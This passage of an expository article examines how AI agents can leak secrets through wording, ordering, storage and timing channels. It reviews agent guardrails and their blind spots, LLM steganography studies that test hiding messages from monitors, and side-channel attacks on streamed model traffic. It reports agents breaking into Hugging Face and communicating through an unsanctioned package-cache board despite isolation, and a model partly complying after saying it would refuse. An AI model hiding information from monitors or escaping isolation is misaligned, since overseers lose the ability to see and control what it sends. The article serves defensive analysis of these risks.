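The same paper surveys six guardrails for agents. Pandey and colleagues read each guardrail's published design, without running the guardrail itself. For each design, they assumed the strongest monitoring it could support and worked out how many of eight classes of authorisation failure such a monitor could catch.

Asking a person to approve each tool call catches none of the eight in their scheme, since the person sees only the current action. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, catches one. RTBAS, which tracks where data came from, catches three, and CaMeL, which adds limits on what each piece of data may do, catches five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which attach secrecy and trust labels to data, catch seven. All six miss the leak that is visible only when two runs are compared, because none of them compares runs. Testing the software could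 reveal bugs that make a guardrail perform worse than designed, but it couldn't show a guardrail detecting this leak without comparing runs or raising false alarms.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) accepts this gap in its system, Fides. Fides restricts direct copying of secret data, but someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions. The paper describes full noninterference as too restrictive, because it would in effect ban every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret.

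One guard outside the survey, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), does compare runs to defend against injected instructions. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent on a version of the outside text with the commands toned down, and it blocks the call if the agent no longer attempts it. This roughly doubled the agent's token use and lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about 3%.

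AttriGuard as it stands would not catch the scheduling leak, because it varies the untrusted text but not the secret. It is also designed to ignore small differences between the two calls, so that the model's randomness doesn't trigger false alarms, and a leak through wording or order could therefore go undetected. The overhead figures suggest that one extra run per action is practical, but a monitor would need many extra runs for a randomised agent.

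### How the agents themselves behaved

A monitor's inability to detect leaks does no harm if the agent never leaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in the 80 scheduling episodes, and Pandey and colleagues ran two smaller tests on the same model. In ten trials it refused every injected instruction to forward material, and in ten others it shared only the narrow part of the calendar that the user had agreed to share. However, ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and no monitor contributed to these results. A different model could leak without the monitors detecting it.

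The failure observed in a live agent is of another type, because a reviewer can see it in one transcript by adding up what the agent disclosed. Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model, was given a calendar task in which the user had limited how much it could disclose in total. It went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs, even though each disclosure was permissible by itself.

A guard can therefore catch it by keeping a running total. One that did so eliminated the failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another guard, which compared each action with the purpose of the task, made little difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit. The 22 in 60 is thus a rate of over-disclosure and does not measure how often agents leak through wording or order.

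### Blocking everything after the secret is read

A single-run monitor can stop every leak if false alarms don't matter. Schneider observes that mechanisms that claim to prevent information flow enforce a stronger policy, one that rules out leaks but also forbids other things. One such policy is the earlier rule against writing to the network after reading a file. The observer then receives only what the agent sent before reading the secret, which cannot depend on the secret.

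The scheduling assistant could not work under this rule because it must read the calendar before offering a slot. Schneider warned of the extreme case, a policy that permits no executions and is never violated.

Several measurements show roughly how much blocking an agent's actions reduces its success on other tasks. Costa and colleagues enforced label-based policies on a simple agent running on GPT-4o, in a benchmark with no attacks. Its completion rate fell from 75% to 37% on office tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, and from 93.3% to 20% on tasks in the chat program Slack, but did not fall on travel tasks. These policies mainly stopped the agent from acting after it had read untrusted text, so a rule about secrets could reduce completion by more or less than this. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard that kept agents from changing anything cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to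 12.5% overall, but left it at about 75% in telecoms, where the tasks rarely required changes. The reduction evidently depends on how often the job needs the blocked action, and a scheduling assistant can't do its job without sending the offer.

In a group of agents, the restriction can also spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated agents that become marked as sensitive once they touch sensitive data and pass the mark on with any context they share. They counted the tool calls that were marked and so risked being blocked. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a task of twenty calls, routing everything through a central coordinator marked about five percentage points more calls than the ideal layout, and connecting the agents in a ring marked about three points more. The mark spread even in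 the ideal layout. The simulation used no language model, so it measures calls at risk, and the effect on finished work is unknown.

Monitors that try to be more selective can produce both false alarms and misses. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports a test of a Fides-style tracker on three agent frameworks, each with ten scenarios that leaked and ten that didn't. The tracker flagged eight of the ten clean scenarios in two of the frameworks, and it missed two or three of the ten leaks in every framework.

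Other systems preserve more performance by covering less. Li and colleagues' system lost at most three percentage points of ordinary performance. It searches outgoing calls for known secrets in a fixed list of encodings, and they acknowledge that it misses secrets that are paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. They use noninterference as a standard for comparison but do not claim to achieve it.

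### Rules about format

A checker can also enforce a rule such as "no invisible characters" one run at a time. Some characters in digital text have no visible shape, so a message can carry extra information in them while looking unchanged to a human reader. The checker can search a single message for these characters without knowing whether they depend on a secret, because the rule forbids them either way. An assistant that puts the same invisible character in every message breaks the rule, even though the character leaks nothing.

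That false alarm hardly matters in English, but it does in Persian, where writers use an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep neighbouring letters from connecting. Esfahbod says in a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list discussion that removing this character makes countless Persian words illegible.

It is also hard to say exactly which characters the rule covers. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three. Some of those may be visible in other programs. A narrower rule does less damage. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes changing the Unicode standard to prohibit several variation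 selectors in a row. These invisible characters select a particular form of the preceding symbol. Prohibiting strings of them does not affect the non-joiner, but it also does not stop messages from hiding information in other invisible characters.

None of these rules stops an assistant from signaling an interview by putting Tuesday first. A single-run rule prevents all leakage only if it allows an agent that has read the secret exactly one output for each combination of public inputs and permitted information. If two outputs are acceptable, the agent can choose between them based on the secret and still obey the rule every time. Blocking everything meets this condition because it leaves only silence. "List the slots by date" meets it for the order of the slots, and the assistant loses only the freedom to put the more convenient one first. To meet it for the wording as well, the rule would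 have to prescribe every sentence the assistant writes.

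## How much wording, formatting, ordering and choice of action can carry

Even if the scheduling assistant has to list the slots by date, it still chooses its wording, the layout of the invitation, which tool to call first and which free slots to offer. Any of these choices could depend on the reason for the Wednesday block. How much they can reveal depends mainly on how many different outputs would be acceptable.

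### What varies and what a reader sees

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists sixteen features of an agent's outgoing text, images and audio that can carry extra data. An agent that writes text and operates tools has five broad kinds of choice.

| What varies | What a reader sees | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spacing | The same words, perhaps with slightly uneven gaps | Screens draw some characters identically and others not at all |
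| Layout and order of fields | A tidy list, table or record | Many lists and records have no single correct order |
| Words and grammar | A fluent message | Synonyms and rephrasings serve equally well |
| Order of actions | A log of sensible steps | The steps don't depend on one another |
| Which correct answer or action the agent picks | A correct answer or a useful action | Several others would have been just as correct |

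A program can detect stray characters in a single message, but choices of wording, order and action leave no such anomaly. A colleague who receives only an invitation the assistant wrote sees its wording but not the order of the assistant's tool calls, while an administrator with access to the log sees both.

Researchers have studied wording more than formatting, ordering or choice of action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures. It also reports a shift from altering an existing text to generating a new one from a prompt. A newly generated text is harder to inspect because there is no original to compare it with.

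### Counting acceptable outputs

If an agent can choose among M acceptable outputs that the observer can tell apart, its choice carries at most log₂ M bits. A message with twenty places where either of two words would do has 2²⁰ possible versions, or about a million, so its wording can carry at most 20 bits. That is more than enough for a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values and needs about 13.3 bits.

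Five independent actions can happen in 5! = 120 orders, so their order can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If the assistant has to read the calendar before doing the other four, only 24 orders remain and the capacity falls to 4.6 bits. The order of ten fields in a record could carry 21.8 bits if the record allows any order. The choice of which of eight equally suitable slots to offer carries three bits.

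Capacities add up when the choices are independent. An assistant that makes twenty free choices between two words, takes five actions in any order and picks one of eight suitable slots has about a billion possible outputs, or 29.9 bits. The total is smaller when one choice rules out another. Sending or not sending a message carries one bit by itself, and so does putting Tuesday or Thursday first. Together they allow only three outputs, because an assistant that stays silent cannot also order the slots, so it can convey about 1.6 bits rather than two.

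Metere concludes that a defender cannot prove that nothing leaks, because an agent can convey information by choosing whether to send a message or stay silent. He aims instead to make the leak too slow to be useful. His conclusion holds as long as the agent itself decides whether a message goes out. These counts exclude the time a message arrives and anything the agent leaves in shared storage, both of which can carry more information.

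### Why natural messages carry less

People and language models prefer some phrasings to others, but the counts above treat every version of a message as equally usable. A sender that ignores those preferences changes its message law, the probability distribution of the messages it sends.

Suppose that at each of the twenty places an honest assistant uses the common word nine times in ten and the rarer one otherwise. A sender that matches these frequencies can convey at most 0.47 bits per place, which is the entropy of a 90/10 choice, or the average uncertainty about which word will appear. The twenty places together then carry at most 9.4 bits, less than half the original figure. They carry even less if the choices are correlated, as when a formal greeting usually comes with a formal closing.

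A sender could still use the full 20 bits by picking each word half the time, but its typical message would then contain ten of the rarer words. An honest assistant would write a message with ten or more of them about seven times in a million, so an inspector who knew the honest assistant's habits could become suspicious after one message. More generally, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the strictest theory of steganography, everyone knows the distribution of innocent messages, and a message with little or no probability under it looks suspicious.

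The task also limits how much a choice can carry. If Tuesday suits everyone and Thursday suits hardly anyone, an assistant that offers Thursday to convey one bit does its job worse, and the user may notice. A sender that expects the receiver to misread some choices must also use part of its capacity for repetition.

### Average uncertainty and a single guess

Even a sender with room for one bit may convey less than that. The 90/10 assistant, which puts Tuesday first with probability 0.9 in interview weeks and 0.1 in others, shows the difference. The usual measure of what it reveals is mutual information:

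I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

Here S is the secret, Z is the message, H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about S in bits before she reads the message, and H(S | Z) is her average uncertainty afterwards. The entropy H(S) equals −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the secret is s.

If the probability of an interview is 0.5, the colleague starts with one bit of uncertainty. Whichever order she sees, one possibility now has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. She has therefore learned about 0.53 bits from the message.

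The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a fixed table Q(z | s) can give across all prior probabilities of the secrets. It is also the highest average rate at which a sender could communicate reliably over many uses of the channel. For the 90/10 assistant, the maximum occurs at even odds, so the capacity is also 0.53 bits per message. If only one week in ten contains an interview, the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits.

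Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that mutual information gives a weak guarantee against an observer who has one guess at the secret. His alternative, min-entropy leakage, compares her chance of guessing correctly before and after she sees the output. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls these chances the prior and posterior vulnerability. In the notation used here they are:

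V(S) = max over s of p(s)

V(S | Z) = Σ over z of max over s of p(s) Q(z | s)

The leakage is log₂ [V(S | Z) / V(S)]. For the 90/10 assistant at even odds, the colleague's chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the leakage is log₂ (0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits.

The two figures differ because mutual information subtracts all the remaining uncertainty, which is nearly half a bit for a one-in-ten chance of error, while min-entropy leakage depends only on how often the best guess is right.

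Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can rank two programs in opposite orders. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives an example in which one program reveals the last nine bits of a 64-bit secret, while another reveals the whole secret about one time in eight and otherwise prints a fixed value. The first program leaks more by mutual information, at nine bits against about 8.2. But an observer who gets one guess at the full secret succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵ against the first program and more than one in eight against the second. Min-entropy leakage, which is based on this probability, is nine bits for the first program and about 61 for the second.

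Min-entropy leakage also fails to capture some leaks. If one week in ten contains an interview, a colleague who always guesses "no interview" is right 90% of the time. Reading the 90/10 assistant's message does not make the colleague's guesses more accurate, because seeing Tuesday first only raises the chance of an interview to 50%. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, although the assistant violates probabilistic noninterference.

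Leakage calculated for one assumed prior can be zero even for an assistant that leaks. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides, avoids this problem by taking the maximum leakage over all priors, called the min-capacity. The min-capacity is zero only when every row of the table is the same, which is exactly probabilistic noninterference for private states that share the same free slots. An auditor who wants one number to test for a leak should therefore use a capacity.

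### Repeated messages

The effect of repetition depends on whether the secret changes. Suppose the colleague asks several times about the same Wednesday, at even odds, and the 90/10 assistant chooses the order afresh each time.

| Messages about the same Wednesday | Mutual information | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.85 bits |
| 2 | 0.74 bits | 90% | 0.85 bits |
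| 3 | 0.86 bits | 97.2% | 0.96 bits |

A second message gives the colleague more information but does not make her more likely to guess correctly. If it agrees with the first, she keeps her guess, and if it disagrees, she is back to even odds. A third message breaks such ties. Neither measure can exceed one bit, however many messages she collects, because the secret is only one bit. If the assistant always gives the same answer for the same calendar, asking again reveals nothing new.

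If the secret is new and unrelated each week, the leaks add up without that limit. Over ten weeks, the same assistant leaks 5.3 bits measured by mutual information, or 8.5 bits measured by min-entropy leakage. The colleague has a 35% chance of guessing all ten secrets correctly, compared with one in 1,024 without the messages.

### What a particular observer can use

These calculations assume that the colleague knows the table Q(z | s) and can draw every conclusion it supports. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures "usable" information, which depends on the decoding methods available to a given observer. It is calculated as how much better the best of those methods performs with the message than without it. A French text can contain a lot of information in the usual sense but no usable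 information for people who read only English.

Usable information is the better measure for estimating what a particular colleague has learnt, but an auditor who wants to guarantee that nothing leaks should assume an observer who knows the rule.

Measurements of leakage have the same limitation. Metere, whose company develops the monitor he describes, wrote fifteen programs that hide data and matching decoders to recover it. He calculated the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. A result of zero means those decoders recovered nothing, but another code might still carry data through the same output.

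### How well current models hide information

The capacities above are upper limits, and models have mostly stayed well below them. In 2024 Motwani and colleagues judged that models' steganographic abilities were limited but improving quickly. Results from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on whether the model only has to pass on a fact it already has or must also work out an answer inside the disguised text.

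In July 2026, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a formatting scheme with two worked examples, or let them design their own schemes. The models had to hide ten values in an answer to an ordinary question. Each value had five possibilities, so an answer could carry at most 23 bits. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then rated each text's suspiciousness from 1 to 10. Several combinations of model and scheme were accurate and scored 3 or less for suspiciousness.

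Almost none succeeded when the model had to calculate the values while writing. The models usually got the first few values right and did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the models worked out the early values internally and then wrote them down. Training produced a similar gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weights model, learnt to pass on values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps, despite a penalty for suspicious text. It had reached only 69% accuracy on hidden calculation after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%.

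The exception was a packing puzzle, in which the visible answer consists of several trial selections of items and the model is largely free to choose which selections to try. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden yes-or-no value through 24 steps. It gave the correct final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any written working. Schulz and colleagues warn that agents' transcripts are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

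This exception matters less for a leaking assistant, which has already read the secret and only needs to pass it on. Schulz and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Zolkowski and colleagues, which found that leading models could pass hidden messages but could track a hidden yes-or-no value through only a few updates.

Longer messages are harder to hide. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to hide a sequence of digits in the first letters of an ordinary answer. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced four-digit sequences in full in 54% of trials, and no model reproduced a sequence of sixteen or more digits in full. The sequences were regular progressions, so the four-digit ones contained less than the 13.3 bits in a random four-digit number. None of the models could reliably hide numbers in spacing or invisible characters. Formatting worked better in Schulz and colleagues' tests, but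 they used different schemes and, when they supplied the scheme, asked for only one or two sentences.

In Karpov's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 always refused to hide messages. GPT-5.2 usually refused, but in 6 of 644 trials it partly complied after saying it would not. These refusals don't show that the models lack the ability. They also don't protect against an accidental dependence, because there is no request to refuse.

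The recipient of a hidden message must be able to recover it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) collected 7,200 responses from three small models and had each model try to read its own hidden messages. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 89% of its messages, Claude-Haiku-4.5 59% and GPT-5.4-mini 53%. These rates measure recovery, not concealment, because some responses contained the message as a visible block of code.

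The receivers differed greatly in how many messages they recovered from identical texts. From 158 texts that hid a message in word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one. All three had been told the general rule but not where in the text to look. In 706 responses, a checking program found the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified. A monitor that searched only for the specified pattern would have missed these messages.

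The recovery figures may also overstate how much the text carried. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in each of 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. It evidently used patterns in English to fill in a likely phrase. A receiver that corrects errors this way can recover a sentence from fewer bits than the sentence appears to need, but would have more trouble with a random password.

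In all these evaluations, the researchers told or trained the models to hide something. The results therefore show what the models could do and give little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted. But revealing a job interview takes only one bit, far less than several of these models managed to hide.

### From bits to harm

Metere's monitor gives each recipient a budget of suspect bits that refills at a fixed rate, and it delays or cancels messages once the budget runs out. Schroeder de Witt argued in June 2026 that a capable sender may use one bit to convey the most damaging fact, and that argument applies to such a budget too.

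The argument depends on what the sender and receiver already have in common. Suppose an agent has read a long personnel file and can send one bit to a receiver that knows what such files contain. If one question about the file stands out to both of them, such as whether the employee has a serious illness, the agent can use the bit to answer it without also having to communicate which question it is answering. Economists call a choice that stands out in this way a Schelling point.

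Earlier theory already allowed for efficient compression, and Schroeder de Witt agrees that the code itself is not new. He is concerned that the sender chooses which fact to preserve according to the damage it will do.

Measures of leakage can account for damage. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes g-leakage, which generalises min-entropy leakage by assigning a gain to each combination of guess and secret. Suppose an employer gains 1 for correctly concluding that there was an interview, 0.1 for correctly ruling one out, and nothing for being wrong. If one week in ten contains an interview, the 90/10 assistant's message raises her expected gain from 0.10 to 0.17. The g-leakage is about 0.77 bits, although the min-entropy leakage is zero. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work but points out that the analyst must specify the gains in advance, while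 strategic agents can choose which fact to exploit.

He concludes that a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer also establishes at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not have enough in common for a harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

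Showing that the sender is not strategic would rule out deliberate selection, but an accidental dependence could still reveal the worst fact. When an attacker injects an instruction, the attacker has already chosen the fact and the agent only has to follow the instruction. Schroeder de Witt also argues that learnt agents have no complete specification of their behaviour, which makes it hard to establish that the sender is not strategic.

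The common-knowledge condition is harder for the agents to meet than the personnel example suggests, because they must agree on which message stands for which answer as well as on the question. Motwani and colleagues list the possible signals and the rules for encoding and decoding them among the things both sides must know.

Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them, though he adds that their success seems to depend on shared material and repeated interaction. A designer could hardly rule out such agreement between two copies of the same model. An assistant and a human colleague may lack a shared convention only until the colleague works out the assistant's rule.

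Limiting capacity is enough to protect some secrets but not others. With M possible outputs, an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try can increase at most M-fold. Twenty leaked bits could therefore make a random 128-bit key about a million times easier to guess, but the chance would still be only 2⁻¹⁰⁸. One leaked bit can at most double the chance, but that is enough to raise it from 50% to 100% if the secret is a yes-or-no fact about an interview and both answers are equally likely.

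A capacity below the entropy of the harmful fact may still be too high. At even odds, the interview has an entropy of one bit. The 90/10 assistant's capacity is 0.53 bits, which meets the condition for a single message, but the colleague still guesses correctly nine times in ten. The limit is stricter for rare facts, since a diagnosis shared by one person in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A designer also has to count every message about the same secret, because ten messages of 0.1 bits each could together reveal a whole bit.

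Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt states a stronger requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. For yes-or-no secrets, he concludes that the designer has to remove the channel, because narrowing it may barely reduce the worst-case harm.

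## Storage and timing channels

An agent can also signal without changing the text of its message. In a storage channel, one party changes shared state and another reads it. In a timing channel, the signal is when something happens or how long it takes.

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives file locks, device-busy flags and the passing of time as examples of what can carry the information. These don't normally hold data, so rules about who may read which file don't cover them. The disk quota in Millen's story was a storage channel of this kind.

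Suppose the scheduling assistant works alongside a booking agent, which reserves rooms for the whole team and must not learn why anyone is busy. If the assistant creates an empty file in a shared folder whenever the Wednesday block is an interview, the file is a storage channel. If it slows the booking agent's jobs in interview weeks by loading a shared machine, the delay is a timing channel.

Some channels are both storage and timing channels. A cache, for example, keeps recent results so that a system needn't compute them again. The cache's contents are stored state, but another agent usually learns whether a result is there by timing a request, since a stored result comes back faster.

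### The shared-resource matrix

Kemmerer's method is a systematic way to find storage and timing channels. An analyst lists every resource that more than one process can read or modify, then splits each resource into attributes, because two processes may see different attributes of the same resource. For example, one may see only whether a file is locked, and another only its size. The analyst then builds a matrix with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation, such as writing or locking a file. A cell contains R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

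The table below adapts the method by giving each agent one column for everything it can do. The assistant and the booking agent share a file store, a task queue, a cache and a rate limit on their combined requests per minute to an outside service. The assistant can write to the file store and add tasks to the queue, while the booking agent can read the file store and carries out the queued tasks.

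| Attribute | Assistant | Booking agent | How the booking agent finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of files in the shared folder | M | R | Opens the file |
| Names of files in the shared folder | M | R | Lists the folder |
| Free space in the file store | R, M | R, M | Checks the figure, or fails to save a file |
| Number and order of waiting tasks | M | R, M | Looks at the queue |
| Which results the cache holds | R, M | R, M | Times a request |
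| Requests left this minute | R, M | R, M | Checks the figure, or gets a refusal |
| Reasons in the private calendar | R | none | Has no access |

A storage channel must meet four conditions. Both processes need access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two need a way to start communicating and stay synchronized. The first six rows meet the first three conditions, because the assistant has an M and the booking agent has an R. One of these rows, file contents, is an ordinary channel that access rules should already cover, so five rows remain to investigate. Kemmerer says that finding a scenario for the fourth condition takes imagination and insight into the system.

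He had deliberate signalling in mind, but an accidental leak does not need the fourth condition. If the assistant saves a long job description whenever it prepares for an interview, the free space shrinks by an amount that reveals the interview, even though nobody arranged a signal.

For a timing channel, Kemmerer requires that both processes have a time reference, such as a clock, and that the sender can affect how long the receiver takes to notice a change. An R or M entry in the matrix records neither. According to the UT Austin lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels*, the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer claims more for it, since it can at least list a shared processor's response time as an attribute. An auditor would still have to work out separately whether one agent can slow the other down. Kemmerer also assumed that only one process is active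 at a time, whereas agents often run in parallel and compete for the same service.

### Indirect reads

The booking agent cannot open the calendar, but it can read things that the assistant changed after reading the calendar. Kemmerer handles such cases by computing the matrix's transitive closure. In his example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of the active user, and a second operation reads that record. Because the record might reveal something about a password, the analyst gives the second operation an R for the password file too. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear.

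In the table, the assistant reads the calendar and can change the queue, and the booking agent reads the queue. The closure therefore adds an R for the calendar to the booking agent's column. With an ordinary program, an auditor could perhaps remove this entry by showing that the code filling the queue never uses the reasons. This is much harder with a language model, because anything it has read may affect anything it does later. Unless the designer separates the part that reads the calendar from the part that adds tasks, the auditor has to keep the entry.

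An entry in the completed matrix marks a possible path but doesn't show whether the assistant uses it. An assistant that adds the same task every week has the same M as one that adds a task only for interviews. Noninterference distinguishes the two because it compares what the booking agent sees when only the reason changes. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2026) connect the two ideas by treating reading and writing as transfers of information. In this view, two processes can communicate without a direct path whenever one can interfere with what the other sees. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both methods to the design of a real secure computer, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

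The matrix also covers only the attributes that the analyst thought to list, so Kemmerer promised more confidence but no guarantee. He recommended repeating the analysis on the formal specification and the code, because an English description cannot reveal every channel.

The system needs many of its shared attributes to work, so Kemmerer next estimates how many bits per second each could carry. Suppose the rate limit is 100 requests per minute and the service reports how many are left. By using between 0 and 100 requests, the assistant could convey up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits per minute, which is about 400 bits per hour. If the booking agent learns only whether its single request went through, the maximum falls to one bit per minute. The operator can then block the channel, add noise to it or ignore it.

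### The shared board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

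The board was a storage channel. The agents had separate sandboxes but installed software from the same package repository, and they wrote messages by creating directories in its cache, which required only the permissions for installing packages. A matrix with a row for directory names in that cache would have had an R and an M for every agent. Some agents first noticed the others through traces of their package installations, so the cache was leaking information about which other agents were running before any of them used it to communicate.

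The incident therefore shows that agents can find and use a storage channel that the people isolating them left open. In one example that METR reproduces, an agent asks another for details of its research in a string of readable English words and abbreviations. Anyone who looked in the right directory could have read it. The incident isn't evidence either way about whether the agents could also hide messages inside ordinary-looking ones, or whether they did.

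### What counts as an observation

Suppose the operator gives the two agents separate storage and makes the assistant list slots by date in a fixed sentence. A colleague now receives "Tuesday at 10:00 or Thursday at 15:00" whatever the reason for the Wednesday block. But if the block is an interview, its calendar entry has a long job description attached, which takes the assistant longer to read. The assistant's reply is then ready five seconds after the request, instead of three for an ordinary meeting.

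If obs(t) contains only the text, the two runs look the same and the assistant satisfies noninterference, but if it also contains the arrival time, they show a violation. Adding a detail to the observation can only make the requirement stricter, because runs that match in text and time also match in text, but runs that match in text may differ in time. As with the order of the slots, an α that leaves out the arrival time hides the leak, even though the colleague's inbox shows the time next to every message.

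Message length matters most to an observer who cannot read the message. Someone watching the office network sees only encrypted traffic but can measure its volume. If the assistant uses a language model on an outside server, it sends the calendar there and gets back private working notes, which may be longer in interview weeks. The invitation is always the same length. The system can then satisfy noninterference for the colleague but violate it for the network observer.

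Errors carry information in the same way. Suppose the attached job description sometimes exceeds a size limit, and the colleague then gets a notice that the assistant could not process a file. A run that ends either in success or in one of three recognisable errors has four outcomes and can carry up to two bits. If the observer sees only whether the run finished, she has a termination channel, which carries at most one bit per run. If she also sees when the run stopped, she has a timing channel too.

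In practice, arrival times also vary with how busy the server is, so an auditor has to compare the distributions of arrival times for different secrets, just as they would compare distributions of outputs for an assistant that chooses its words at random.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

Commercial language-model services also leak information in this way, and the evidence is better than for scheduling assistants. Most stream their answers, sending each token (a word or piece of a word) as soon as the model produces it. The usual encryption for web traffic hides the text but leaves the size of each message visible, apart from a constant overhead. An eavesdropper can therefore see the sequence of message sizes and the time between messages. These are side channels, because neither the user nor the service means to send the eavesdropper anything.

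In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal what a user is asking a language model about. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from various providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added stray spaces to make each query unique, so that the providers' caches would not affect the timing. They trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 wordings left out of the training data.

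Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that it flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the paper puts guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Sizes usually revealed more about the topic than times did. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from times alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent an estimated 18 tokens at once, times gave the higher score, 83.4% against 78.5% from sizes. Raising the temperature made no statistically significant difference in a test on GPT-4o, so more random wording did not hide the topic.

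A real eavesdropper would have to find a rare topic among many other conversations. McDonald and Bar Or projected a classifier's performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that it could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms.

This projection is fragile because a single false alarm can reduce the estimated precision from 100% to about 10%. At 50% recall, the estimate for four of the models is 10.5%, which is what one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce. A test of that size cannot show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading and note that noise on real networks could weaken the attack, while more training data or several conversations by the same user could strengthen it. The classification scores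 are firmer evidence that sizes and times depend on the topic, and any such dependence violates noninterference for an observer on the network.

Other researchers had already found related leaks, which McDonald and Bar Or summarise:

- Weiss and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted packets to work out the length of each token, then had a language model reconstruct plausible sentences that fitted those lengths.
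- Carlini and Nasr exploited techniques that let a model produce easy passages faster than difficult ones, so that the rhythm of the answer reveals something about its content.
- Zhang and colleagues inferred the language of a translation from the total response time, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.
- Zheng and colleagues sent test prompts to a service whose users shared a cache. An unusually fast reply meant that someone else had recently sent a similar prompt.

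The last attack corresponds to the cache row in the matrix, except that one customer replaces the assistant and another replaces the booking agent.

### Fixes by the model providers

McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies: adding random-length padding to each piece of the answer, sending tokens in batches, and injecting fake packets at random intervals. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because the remedies were less effective on it than on most models.

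| Remedy | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models tested, but it is not a reliable fix. Although Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, the best classifier scored 83.5%. The number and timing of the batches still depend on the answer.

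The researchers began notifying the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, some other providers had declined, and several had not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as the internet company Cloudflare had done after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. All the measurements predate these fixes. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though a score of 92.9% leaves the services far from noninterference, and a better classifier could exploit the remaining leakage.

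### Removing or dividing shared state

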